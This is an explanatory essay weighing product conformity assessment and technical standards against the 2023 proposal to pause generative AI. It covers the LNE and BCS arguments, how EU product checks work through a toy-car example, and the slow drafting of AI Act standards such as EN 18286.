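# Conformity assessment and technical standards as an alternative to pausing generative AI

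## The argument for product checks instead of a pause

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce text, images, code, audio or video on request. The best-known example is the chatbot ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Others include the image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Developers train these systems by running an algorithm on a very large collection of examples until it can continue a text or compose a picture in a way that resembles them. Since 2023, engineers, regulators and campaigners have disagreed about how to keep generative AI under control. Some want to pause its development, while others want to check it against technical standards, as inspectors check protective equipment or medical devices.

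A technical standard is a published document that sets requirements or test methods for a product, a service or a way of working. Committees usually write standards by agreement, and nobody has to follow one unless a law or contract requires it. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) lists the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) among the main standards bodies for information technology. Conformity assessment means showing that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. A laboratory may test a sample, an auditor may review a company's records, and a certification body may then issue a certificate. A pause is a halt to training or releasing AI models above some threshold, for a fixed time or until certain conditions are met.

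### The open letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) brought the idea of a pause to a wide public. The institute is a think tank whose founders include the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn (Fortune, 2023). The letter called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the halt should be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange the halt quickly. The institute's page lists 31,810 signatures.

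The request was narrower than many of its critics assumed. Two days after the letter became public, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not affect AI research in general or systems already on the market. It would apply to the few companies able to train anything larger than GPT-4, and regulators could set the threshold by the amount of computation used in training. The institute suspected that these companies would welcome a pause but feared their rivals, and that a joint commitment would relieve the pressure on each of them.

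The companies were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols with independent experts. The protocols, subject to outside audit, were meant to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The Future of Life Institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm, and "a robust auditing and certification ecosystem". Its *Policymaking in the Pause* (April 2023) made mandatory third-party auditing and certification the first of seven recommendations, and proposed basing the scheme on the conformity assessments in the European Union's draft AI Act. Accredited auditors would test general-purpose systems for dangers such as weaponisation before release. Developers would receive a certificate only after showing that they had taken suitable measures against the risks and disclosed those that remained.

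The institute and its opponents both wanted product checks, but they disagreed about what developers may do until those checks exist. The institute argued that governance moves slowly while competition pushes companies to move fast, so a halt would give governance time to catch up. The weak point in this argument is the length of the halt, since the institute conceded in its FAQs that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Urs Gasser, a professor of public policy at the Technical University of Munich, raised the same problem in a TUM interview, *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (2023). He thought it impossible to enforce the moratorium worldwide or to put the rules in place within six months. The six months were therefore either the first part of a much longer halt or too short for their purpose.

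The standards bodies IEC, ISO and ITU also replied, describing their documents as "appropriate guardrails" for AI development and inviting others to join the drafting, according to Digital Watch's *IEC, ISO, and ITU respond to open letter asking for a pause*. The institute cited this reply in its policy brief as a sign that the three bodies could help. They have held the same position since, most recently in the joint Seoul Statement, presented in ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025).

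### The LNE argument, premise by premise

The clearest statement of the rival view came in June 2024 from Olivier Galibert and Swen Ribeiro, research engineers at the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), France's national laboratory for measurement and testing. Galibert and Ribeiro, in *Generative AI*, wrote a short opinion article for an industry magazine, and they did not lay it out as a formal argument. Laid out as one, it runs like this:

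1. Generative AI systems produce persuasive output that can be false.
2. They are no more radical a change than the internet or the smartphone.
3. Even a temporary pause in development is "naive and illusory".
4. Private companies with colossal resources control the technology, so society urgently needs to limit it.
5. Products on the market already have a system of conformity assessment and standards.
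6. Competent assessors of AI exist, LNE among them.

Therefore politicians should put a system of the same kind in place for generative AI, and should let development continue.

Readers can check three of the argument's claims: that the output is unreliable, that other products undergo checks, and that competent assessors exist. The comparison with the internet and the call for limits on private power are judgements. The dismissal of a pause combines a prediction that it would not happen or would not hold with a judgement of the people who want one.

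There is good evidence that generative AI is unreliable. Galibert and Ribeiro give the example of biographies in which ChatGPT supplies wrong dates and links to sites that do not exist. The model learned from its training that factual statements often contain strings beginning with "www", but not what those strings are for. Its polished prose misleads readers, who usually take such prose as a sign of a careful author. In an experiment by Stanford researchers, participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. These findings do not establish how often a given system errs, which has to be measured anew for every model.

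The comparison with the internet and the smartphone has much less support. Galibert and Ribeiro write that they do not see generative AI as a more radical revolution, but when they ask whether it might change production as electricity did, they answer that nobody knows yet. That answer is honest, but it cannot support the comparison. The signatories of the open letter feared a loss of human control over civilisation, and if they were right about the stakes, a precedent from consumer electronics is of little use. The precedent is also not entirely comforting, because the tests a smartphone must pass before sale cover radio emissions and electrical safety but not what its applications do to the people who use them.

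Galibert and Ribeiro give one reason for calling a pause illusory, that "there is no turning back". Others have argued the point more fully. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* raises difficulties in American law. Congress has broad but not unlimited powers over commerce, and the constitutional protection for receiving information might cover the collection of training data. Greg Benson, a computer scientist quoted in ITPro's *What would pausing AI development actually achieve?*, thought a pause virtually impossible because individuals can now build and run their own language models. His objection doesn't apply to the pause the institute wanted, which covered only training runs above the level of GPT-4. According to the institute's policy brief, such a run needs thousands of specialised chips working for months.

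Rivals who refuse to stop are a more serious problem. The institute answered that six months would not be long enough for anyone to catch up. That is plausible, but it becomes less so with every month added to finish the governance work. The institute also pointed to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. Asilomar shows that researchers can stop voluntarily, but it is weaker evidence that companies with large investments at risk would do the same. On balance, a universal, verified halt looked unlikely in 2023, and the World Economic Forum's *How can we best navigate the frontier of AI regulation?* said that September that it "was never expected to happen". "Unlikely" is still a weaker claim than "illusory", and a later section considers whether a different design could do better.

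Galibert and Ribeiro share the institute's concern about private power. The institute complained that decisions were in the hands of "unelected tech leaders", and Galibert and Ribeiro want politicians to take charge.

Galibert and Ribeiro gloss over how much product checks vary when they speak of systems "that exist for all products placed on the market". Strict product laws require formal assessment only for some goods, such as medical devices. More importantly, a system that works for other products still has to work for AI. In the preamble to *Règlement 2026/1744* (2026), EU lawmakers conceded that both the standards for high-risk AI and the national frameworks for conformity assessment had fallen behind schedule. The AI Certification Working Group (2024), an expert group, found that trusted certification bodies were already in place, but it also found weak demand, minimal investment and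 doubts about whether the standards would be ready.

LNE is an experienced assessor of AI systems. Galibert and Ribeiro report that it has carried out more than 1,000 assessments, in fields such as medicine, defence and autonomous vehicles, and has had a certification scheme for AI since 2021. According to LNE's March 2024 brochure, *Certification de processus pour l’intelligence artificielle*, the scheme certifies how a company designs, develops, evaluates and maintains its AI. Auditors visit at the start, return after 12 and 24 months, and renew the certificate after three years. Because the certificate covers the company's process, a company can hold it without LNE having measured how often its chatbot makes up facts.

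In the slide presentation *IA en métrologie et métrologie pour l'IA*, Agnès Delaborde, who heads LNE's AI evaluation department, went through the basic principles of metrology, the science of measurement, and raised questions about almost every one, including which units, reference methods and reference values to use. She noted that many regard current evaluation methods as empirical and subjective, with uncertainties that accumulate uncontrolled, and she described conformity assessment for AI as an emerging framework that lacks methods and reference values. Her account damages the sixth premise more than any outsider's criticism has, because she is in charge of the work.

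Other assessors are in a similar position. In April 2026, Marc Roussel, an executive at the certification company Bureau Veritas, said the firm's long-established audit methods would probably be ineffective and too slow for AI, as LeMagIT's *AI Act : Bureau Veritas lance un service d’audit* reports. He was launching an automated replacement at the time. The British Standards Institution (BSI) now tests finished chatbots for correct answers, factual consistency and toxicity, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. But in October 2026 it was still working towards the official designation it needs to certify high-risk biometric systems under EU law. Assessors can test some things well, but they have not yet shown that they can certify a general-purpose model as safe.

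LNE also has a commercial interest in product checks. Galibert and Ribeiro present the laboratory as the trusted third party that politicians can rely on, and its brochure promises customers a competitive advantage and effective marketing arguments. LNE is also a public body under the ministry for industry, and LNE (2025) announced its participation in INESIA, the French counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Its commercial interest does not make its argument wrong, and Gasser, who has no tests to sell, reached much the same conclusion and favoured an "AI technical inspection agency". But the interest is a reason to examine the premise about competent assessors most closely, because there LNE is vouching for a service it sells. The same caution applies to companies that would be audited. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* collects comments in which members of TechNet, an American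 industry association, called mandatory independent audits premature, and they were speaking for companies that would have to undergo them.

### Two other cases against a pause

BCS, the chartered professional body for information technology in Britain, published its own case against the pause in 2023. It argued that a pause would not work in practice, would delay research on disease and climate change, and would be "asymmetric", because criminals and uncooperative states would carry on while everyone else stopped. The asymmetry objection is the best of the three, and it gives a reason for rejecting a pause, whereas Galibert and Ribeiro only label it. The objection about lost research is mistaken because BCS thought the institute wanted to halt all AI research and development, which the letter had expressly ruled out. A weaker form of the objection would hold if progress in medicine or climate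 science came to depend on the very largest models, but BCS did not argue that; it held that most useful AI is narrow and specialised.

BCS also thought it somewhat misleading to suggest that "too powerful" AI would emerge within six months, or even six years. This forecast matters because waiting for standards carries little risk if dangerous AI is not close, but that risk becomes the main issue if it is.

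Like LNE, BCS wanted independent audits, but it put as much weight on people as on products and called for professional registration of those who build AI. It also proposed health warnings, informed consent for users, and sandboxes, in which companies try out systems under a regulator's supervision. BCS was blunter than LNE about the state of the profession. It wrote that no independently accredited certification schemes or auditors for AI existed, that the necessary international standards were at least 12 to 18 months away, and that the companies already offering audit-like services were no more regulated than AI development itself. LNE, however, had been running its own scheme since 2021. Both accounts can be right only if LNE's scheme lacked the independent accreditation BCS had in mind, or if BCS was looking mainly at Britain.

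Of these critics, the Responsible AI Institute, which develops assessments for AI systems, agreed most with the letter, though it rejected the pause. In *Generative AI Needs Guardrails, Not a Pause*, Casovan and Shankar argued that research would continue in secret, that a pause would need strong government oversight, which barely existed, and that useful work such as predicting protein shapes would suffer. They endorsed the letter's demands for audited safety protocols and a certification ecosystem. Unlike Galibert and Ribeiro, they thought rapidly growing capabilities could soon have major effects on jobs and democracy. They also wanted lawmakers to regulate particular uses, such as by banning sexual deepfakes made without consent. Like LNE, they ended by describing their own conformity assessment scheme.

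Their point about government oversight also counts against product checks. If the state is too weak to make a handful of companies stop, it may also be too weak to make them submit to a test, or to keep a model that fails off the market. Voluntary certification would not cover companies that decline it.

People who work in compliance did not all oppose the letter. Thomas Spaeing, chairman of the BvD, a German association of data protection professionals, signed it. The EFDPO's *6-month pause for AI development* (2023) quotes him as saying he did so because monitoring, including testability and risk management, was not taking place. He had noticed the same gap as LNE and wanted development to wait until it was filled.

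### What would have to be true

Even if a pause is not feasible, it does not follow that product checks would work. That claim needs its own evidence, but most of Galibert and Ribeiro's article describes the problem and the laboratory.

Before a generative system can be checked, somebody has to define what it must and must not do, in terms that an assessor can test. Engineers on a standards committee have no mandate to decide how much disinformation or job loss a society should accept. The Responsible AI Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps* says that governments have to set the objectives, which standards can then serve. Defining requirements is harder for a chatbot than for a helmet. BCS observed that audits and sandboxes depend on knowing a system's intended use, and a general-purpose chatbot has no single intended use.

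The tests must then separate systems that meet the requirements from those that do not, and Delaborde finds that methods and reference values for doing this are missing. Gasser added that some systems change as people use them, so a test result may not stay valid for long. A failed test must also have consequences. A certificate that a company buys to impress its customers does not keep any product off the market. If an assessor's refusal is binding, the developer has to hold the model back until it passes, so this alternative to a general pause still involves pausing individual products.

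Product checks normally take place before sale, whereas the institute wanted to halt training. The LNE argument therefore holds only if the serious harms arise after release, when a certificate can prevent them, rather than while a company is training a model or using it internally.

Finally, society has to be able to absorb and repair the harms that occur while committees are still drafting standards. Galibert and Ribeiro's brief comparison with the internet and the smartphone therefore matters more than anything else in their article. If the comparison holds, waiting for standards means a few more years of invented biographies and insecure code. If it does not, it would have been safer to follow the institute's proposal and write the protocols before training larger models.

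## How conformity assessment works for ordinary products

Galibert and Ribeiro want a system for generative AI like the one that already covers toys, lifts and medical devices. International standards describe how to show that any product meets requirements. European law determines which products need such proof before sale, and how much of it must come from third parties.

### The steps of an assessment

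ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020), known to engineers as ISO/IEC 17000, sets out the basic vocabulary and treats every assessment as the same series of steps. ISO/IEC (2025) explain the steps in more detail in a draft guideline for designers of assessment schemes, and Portail Qualité's *Technical Standardization · Conformity Assessment* (2024), an official Luxembourg guide, charts what passes from each step to the next.

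Selection comes first. It starts with the need to show that something meets stated requirements, for example that a new model of electric kettle is safe. The assessor chooses the standard to apply and, since nobody can test every kettle, decides how many to take from the production line. The result is a plan and a sample.

During determination, a laboratory tests the sampled kettles and records the results. For other objects, this step may be an inspection or an audit of company records. The findings apply only to the items examined, and a laboratory may report its measurements without stating whether the kettles passed.

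A reviewer then checks the evidence to see whether the laboratory used the right requirements and followed the prescribed methods. On that basis, somebody decides whether the kettle has met the requirements, a step ISO/IEC call "the defining activity of conformity assessment". A negative decision ends the process, while a positive one leads to attestation, the issue of a certificate, mark or other statement of conformity. The statement can cover every kettle of that model even though the laboratory had evidence about only a few, which is reasonable only if the factory makes them all alike.

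Surveillance checks that a certified product still meets the requirements. The assessor takes new samples, repeats the earlier steps, and then keeps the certificate in force, suspends it or withdraws it. Some schemes rely on an expiry date instead. ISO/IEC say surveillance is needed where a factory produces continuously or where the product can change significantly over time. They add that the cost of surveillance can determine whether companies use a scheme.

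All of these steps depend on clear requirements. A scheme's requirements may be as general as "safe to use", but ISO/IEC recommend stating results with limiting values and tolerances, so that different assessors reach the same verdict. Very detailed rules produce more consistent verdicts than loose ones, but they fit fewer products and can hold up improvements.

### Who assesses, and what they certify

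A maker that assesses its own product is the first party, and its statement that the product conforms is called a declaration. Hiring a consultant does not change this if the maker controls the consultant's work. A second party has an interest in using the product, such as a supermarket chain that sends auditors to its suppliers. A third party is independent of the maker and has no interest in using the product. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, only a third party can certify.

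Portail Qualité accepts first-party assessment, in which the maker assesses its own product, for simple, low-risk products and for new and complex ones that the maker understands better than any outsider. In the second case, the maker needs an accredited in-house department that is separate from design, production and sales. AI developers could reasonably claim this exception, since they know their models better than any laboratory does. But the exception would then cover the products for which LNE and BCS most want an independent opinion.

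Testing, inspection and certification are different services. Testing measures a characteristic by a set procedure, such as how hot a kettle's handle gets. Inspection compares an object with requirements and leaves room for professional judgement, as when an engineer examines a newly installed lift. Certification is the final step, a formal statement that requirements have been met, and it can rest on tests, inspections, audits or a mixture.

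Buyers also need to know what a certificate covers. Under ISO/IEC 17065, a body can certify that a model of kettle meets the requirements for kettles. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, it can certify a company's management system, meaning that the company has suitable procedures and follows them. The best-known example is certification to ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, but a company with that certificate can still make a bad kettle. LNE's certificate for AI is harder to classify. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a report from the European standards bodies, groups processes with products under ISO/IEC 17065, but LNE's auditors examine how a company works, much as they would for a management system.

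### Accreditation

A certificate is only as reliable as the body that issues it, so accreditation bodies check the assessors. Accreditation is a formal statement that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent in a specific activity. Each EU member state appoints a single accreditation body, which exercises public authority, operates on a non-profit basis and does not compete with the assessors it oversees.

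CEN-CENELEC arrange conformity assessment in five levels. The lowest level contains the product or company and the requirements it must meet. The second contains the rules of particular certification schemes, the third contains the general standards for each kind of assessment, such as ISO/IEC 17065, and the fourth contains the requirements for an assessor's competence. The top level is ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies.

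Accreditation bodies evaluate one another, since no higher authority accredits them. Those that pass recognise each other's work, so a certificate from an accredited body in Luxembourg is valid across Europe and in many countries beyond. Accredited assessors can still fail, as a later section describes. Accreditation also covers only the activities it names, so accreditation for testing toys does not show that a laboratory can test chatbots. An accreditation body can hardly judge that ability until there are agreed methods to judge it against.

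### The European product rules

Conformity assessment is voluntary in much of the world's trade, but the EU requires it by law for many goods. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, describes the New Legislative Framework, which consists of two acts from 2008. One contains model provisions that lawmakers use when writing the rules for each product group, and the other governs accreditation. Since 2019 a separate regulation has covered how the market is policed.

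Product laws of this kind set broad safety duties, called essential requirements, and leave the details to standards. A law may require a toy to be safe without listing every test the maker has to run. There are about 27,000 European standards, of which some 3,650 are harmonised standards that support EU law, according to the Romanian news report *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an* in Gândul.

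Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain how a European standard acquires legal effect. The Commission sends the European standards bodies a request that names the legal provisions the standard should support. A committee drafts the standard and adds an annex that matches its clauses to those provisions, and independent consultants check the match. After the national standards bodies vote, the Commission can cite the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Only this citation creates the presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume that a maker who follows the standard has met the duties it covers.

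The presumption shifts the burden of evidence. A maker who follows the cited standard must show that the product meets its clauses, but need not defend the choice of tests. Makers may use a different method, but they must then prove that it satisfies the law. Authorities can still act against a dangerous product that met every clause. One weakness of the arrangement is that a law can take effect before its standards exist, which leaves makers with no agreed way to prove that they comply. Writing a European standard takes six years on average, according to Gândul.

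Once the evidence is complete, the maker signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. This is the maker's own claim that the product meets the EU laws that require the mark, and for many goods no outsider has examined the product. Shoppers easily mistake the mark for official approval.

National authorities mainly inspect products that are already on sale, and they can order a maker to withdraw them from shops or recall them from customers. Going by Ashton's figures, they seem to check very little of what people buy. In 2024 they checked 102 products per million inhabitants, and the Commission judged market surveillance insufficient. Customs officers carried out 82 checks per million imports that year, down from 203 in 2022, because online shopping had multiplied the number of parcels.

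In 2025 the authorities issued 4,671 alerts about dangerous products through Safety Gate, the EU's warning system, more than twice as many as in 2022. In a campaign that spring, they checked toys and small electronic devices from four large online marketplaces. Of these products, 55% broke the rules, and 84% of those tested in laboratories were rated dangerous. The authorities had chosen goods with a particular risk, so these rates do not describe the market as a whole.

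### From self-declaration to outside review

The amount of outside assessment depends on the product. The 2008 framework offers lawmakers a menu of 16 procedures, or modules, with letters from A to H. Several of them involve a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has designated to assess products before sale. The main routes, as CEN-CENELEC describe them, are these:

| Module | Who checks the design | Who checks production |
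|---|---|---|
| A | The maker | The maker |
| A2 | The maker | The maker; a notified body or accredited in-house body also tests samples at random intervals |
| B, then C | A notified body examines the design, a specimen or both | The maker |
| B, then D | As above | The maker runs a quality system for production, and a notified body assesses that system |
| G | A notified body verifies every product | The same verification covers production |
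| H | The maker, under a full quality system that a notified body assesses | The maker, under the same system |
| H1 | As in H, but a notified body also examines the design and certifies it | The maker, under the same system |

A later letter does not mean a stricter procedure. Module G suits a one-off machine, because a notified body examines each item. Under module H, the notified body assesses the maker's quality system and may do less testing of actual products than under A2. This is convenient for a company that often releases new models, but much of the evidence that its products comply then comes from its own procedures. The AI Act's procedures, which a later section examines, resemble modules A and H1.

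### A toy car, from hazard list to recall

In a hypothetical example, a company wants to sell a wooden toy car with painted wheels 28 millimetres across, for children aged one and over. The EU's 2009 Toy Safety Directive applies, though a newer regulation is due to replace it. The test limits come from the 2014 edition of EN 71-1, the European standard for the mechanical and physical properties of toys.

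The company begins by listing hazards. A wheel could come off and choke a child, the wood could splinter, and the paint could contain lead. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes how manufacturers rank hazards in a matrix of severity and likelihood. Choking can kill, so it belongs in the highest severity class even if it rarely happens.

Manufacturers in established sectors then reduce each risk in a fixed order, according to Pouget and Zuhdi. They first try to make the design safe, then add protective measures, and only then turn to warnings. The toy company could make the wheels too big to swallow or fix them more firmly to the car. A warning would not be enough, because the directive bars companies from labelling a toy unsuitable for children under three when it is plainly meant for them.

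The company keeps the small wheels and strengthens the axles. The essential requirement is that toys for children under 36 months, and any parts that come off them, must be too large to swallow or inhale. Clause 5.1 of EN 71-1, "General requirements", makes this testable. No loose part may fit entirely inside a small cylinder, and no part that would fit may come off during a series of rough treatments. The main ones for this car are:

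| Clause | Test | What the laboratory does |
|---|---|---|
| 8.2 | Small parts cylinder | Places the part, without squeezing it, in a cylinder 31.7 mm wide and between 25.4 and 57.1 mm deep |
| 8.3 | Torque test | Twists the wheel with up to 0.34 newton metres |
| 8.4 | Tension test | Pulls the wheel with 90 newtons for ten seconds |
| 8.5 | Drop test | Drops the car five times from 850 mm onto a covered steel plate |
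| 8.7 | Impact test | Drops a 1 kg weight on the car from 100 mm |

A pull of 90 newtons is roughly the weight of nine kilograms, and the wheel either holds or comes off. A second standard, EN 71-3, requires soaking the paint for two hours in dilute hydrochloric acid at body temperature to imitate a child's stomach. The directive allows no more than 23 milligrams of dissolved lead per kilogram of scraped-off paint. People had to agree on these numbers because none of them marks a natural boundary between safe and unsafe, but a technician can now apply them without deciding how much risk a child should run.

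The car passes. Cited standards cover all its hazards, so the company can use module A and needs no notified body. If the company had used a new material that the standards didn't cover, it would have needed a notified body's examination under module B, followed by module C. The company files the test reports, signs the declaration and puts a CE mark and a batch number on the car. It has to keep the technical documentation for ten years.

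A year later the factory switches to a cheaper glue. An inspector buys one of the cars and sends it to a laboratory, where a wheel comes off at 60 newtons and fits inside the cylinder. The new cars differ from the ones originally tested, so the test report does not protect the company. The company has to stop sales and recall the cars with the weak glue, which it can identify by batch number. The authority issues a Safety Gate alert so that other countries can look for the cars.

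Ashton reports that toys accounted for 16% of alerts in 2025, second only to cosmetics. Authorities checking online shops also found six cases in which a product reappeared after a very large platform had removed it, according to results published in July 2025.

### What makes the system work

The toy company can state what its car is for, and the rest of the assessment depends on that purpose. The child's age determines which clauses apply, and the company must also allow for foreseeable misuse, such as a child chewing the wheels. BCS pointed out that a general-purpose chatbot has no such stated purpose to start from.

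It also helps that people already know how toys hurt children. Pouget and Zuhdi note that product safety law has traditionally dealt with health and physical safety, where makers can grade an injury as minor or serious. Grading an invasion of privacy or an act of discrimination is much harder, and courts in different EU countries may disagree about it. Bisconti and Galisai observe that the likelihood of harm is also difficult to estimate for novel AI models.

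Tests have to be repeatable. Bisconti and Galisai write that standardisation assumes stable methods that independent parties can apply with consistent results. Two laboratories that pull on identical wheels with 90 newtons, for example, should reach the same verdict. A product can pass without being infallible. Medical tests for conditions such as HIV are sometimes wrong, but Pouget and Zuhdi describe an EU specification that sets the thresholds they must reach. It also fixes the number of experiments, whether experts or laypeople carry them out, and what they measure. Chatbots sometimes make things up, but that does not in itself rule out product checks. Assessors would need to specify just as precisely which questions to ask, how often to ask them, and what counts as a wrong answer.

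A test result also stays valid only while the design stays the same. Cooley's *The new blue* (2022), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance on product rules, explains when a modified product counts as new. The main considerations are whether its performance, purpose or type has changed in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and whether the hazard has changed or the risk has grown. The EU framework concentrates on when a product first goes on the market, and in 2022 the Commission's evaluation found that it might need updating even for physical products, because people repair and recycle them. A change of glue affects only the cars the factory makes afterwards, whereas a developer can alter an online chatbot for all its users overnight.

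Recall is the last safeguard, and it works because a defective toy usually harms one child at a time and parents can return it. An online chatbot is in one respect easier to recall, since the provider can switch it off for everybody at once. But if the provider has published the model's files, nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

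## Turning legal duties into technical standards for AI

The maker of the toy car could look up the tests before building it, but companies that sell AI in Europe have had to wait for theirs. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets out duties in the same broad terms as other product laws. Many of these duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or assesses creditworthiness, and AI that serves as a safety component in lifts or medical devices. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to supply the details. The two had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021.

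### One standard from request to legal effect

The Commission circulated a draft of its request for standards in May 2022, half a year before the release of ChatGPT. It issued the formal version, C(2023)3215, on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The AI Act was not yet law, so the engineers began work to support a text that was still changing. In 2025 the Commission replaced the request with C(2025)3871, which covers the high-risk requirements of the final Act. EN 18286, on quality management, is the first standard from this work to acquire legal effect.

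| Stage | Date | Time since the first request |
|---|---|---|
| Commission issues the first request | 22 May 2023 | – |
| Commission reviews all the drafts | February 2025 | about 21 months |
| CEN and CENELEC agree on measures to speed up the work | 14–16 October 2025 | nearly 29 months |
| CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 | 12 July 2026 | nearly 38 months |
| EN 18286 acquires legal effect | 14 October 2026 | nearly 41 months |

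The last two dates come from Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The standard gets its legal effect from Implementing Decision 2026/2274, through which the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. The standard was adopted 1,147 days after the first request and cited 94 days later, a total of 1,241 days, or about three years and five months.

That is faster than the six-year average for European standards, but slow for AI. Hallensleben (2025), the committee's chair at the time, wrote in *Generative AI and international standardization* that standards bodies can often work somewhat faster than lawmakers. But EN 18286 took longer from request to citation than the AI Act took from proposal to adoption, which was about three years. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a reform to cut the average for standards to four years (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash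 standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*). EN 18286 already took less time than that, so the reform alone would not have produced it sooner.

The project's size explains part of the delay. By early 2025, according to Hallensleben, JTC 21 had more than 140 experts and over 40 work items, and another 1,000 to 2,000 people contributed through national committees. He called it the biggest standardisation effort in Europe to date. The Commission had given the experts, who usually choose their own topics and pace, a list of topics and a deadline of autumn 2025.

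The drafts also had quality problems. About a dozen officials reviewed all of them in February 2025, and the European Commission later told the Ombudsman that the main faults concerned how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered.

The Commission ruled out adopting ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, because its aim and its definition of risk differ from those of the AI Act, although adopting it could have saved the committee time. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which a company can read as a threat to its own objectives, whereas the Act defines risk as the probability and severity of harm. A company could therefore manage its risks well in ISO's sense while its software harmed other people.

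### What EN 18286 requires

EN 18286 applies to organisations in any sector that provide AI systems. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, they must define, put in place and maintain a quality management system, with rules for governance, documentation and control over a product's whole life. The standard supports Article 17 of the AI Act, which lists what a quality management system must include. Among other things, a provider must have written procedures for design, testing, data management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, and decide which managers and staff are responsible for each.

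A company that sells a program for ranking job applicants, for example, would use its quality management system to specify who approves a new version, which tests come before release, where the results are kept, and who acts when a rejected applicant complains. An auditor can check all of that by reading documents and interviewing staff. But a testing procedure doesn't set the result a program must achieve, so two companies could follow equally good procedures while one program wrongly rejected twice as many qualified applicants as the other.

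Any limits on how AI systems behave would belong in other standards, such as prEN 18229-2, which JTC 21 is drafting on accuracy and robustness. The law firm Arthur Cox points out in its *Horizon Scanner* (2026) that the presumption of conformity conferred by EN 18286 extends only to Article 17. A provider who follows EN 18286 therefore still has to show by other means that its system is accurate, secure and open to human oversight. CEN-CENELEC overstated the importance of EN 18286, which covers company procedures, when it announced it with the words "This standard changes everything".

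Under the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards, requirements should concern the design and properties of a product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. EN 18286 could hardly meet that criterion, because Article 17 itself regulates the company. Regulating the company makes sense, since a provider with no record of its tests cannot show that its product is safe. But the first AI standard with legal effect is therefore more like ISO 9001 than the toy standard with its 90-newton pull.

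### The other drafts, and the attempt to speed them up

The Commission's request covers ten areas: quality management, risk management, datasets, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. In October 2025, with most of this work late, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls an exceptional package of measures. They aimed to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

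Normally a working group drafts a standard until nearly everyone agrees. The draft then goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body, and then to a formal vote. The boards instead asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would receive these drafts for information and final comments. If the public enquiry went well, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote.

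Skipping the vote means that JTC 21 will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, so the first version can be published with faults that commenters have already pointed out. The Commission can still refuse to cite that first version. It has decided to review the AI standards with its own staff instead of the outside consultants it often uses, and most of its observers in JTC 21 come from a unit that is also part of the review team. Officials who know the drafts well can catch problems early, but they may also find it harder to reject a text they have helped with for years.

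CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the Commission stressed its urgent need for the "long-overdue" standards at a JTC 21 meeting in Copenhagen that November, when they were at varying stages of maturity. A year later, CEN-CENELEC still described the standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging as forthcoming. Arthur Cox's update of 2 December 2026 mentions the citation of EN 18286 but of no other AI standard.

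The shortcut also caused a dispute with the international standards bodies. JTC 21 had planned to reuse as much as it could from SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, and the European and international bodies had been developing some standards in parallel. The international side paused this parallel work after the October decision, according to an opinion article by Peter Brown for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. Brown accuses CEN and CENELEC of abandoning consensus under pressure from the Commission. He warns that standards written without an open process could conflict with World Trade Organization guidelines, and that companies may face different rules in Europe and elsewhere.

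Brown writes as a critic and relies partly on what unnamed ISO and IEC officials told him privately. "Abandoned" is also too strong, because the public enquiry remained open to everyone. But he fairly points out that European countries vote on international standards and again on European ones, while countries outside the European system have no vote on European standards that their exporters may need to follow. The break was probably not complete. According to 24 Chasa's *ЕС възприе китайски стандарт за качеството на данните при изкуствения интелект*, China's market regulator announced at a press conference on 24 November 2026 that the EU had adopted an international standard on data quality for AI, developed under Chinese leadership. If so, Europe still adopts finished international standards even where joint drafting has stalled.

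### How late standards delayed the law

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as recruitment, and a year later to AI in regulated products. As the first date approached, companies had no agreed way to prove they complied. The Commission proposed its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, on 19 November 2025 (European Trade Union Confederation, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12*, 2025). That was the second day of the Copenhagen meeting at which the Commission was urging the committee to hurry.

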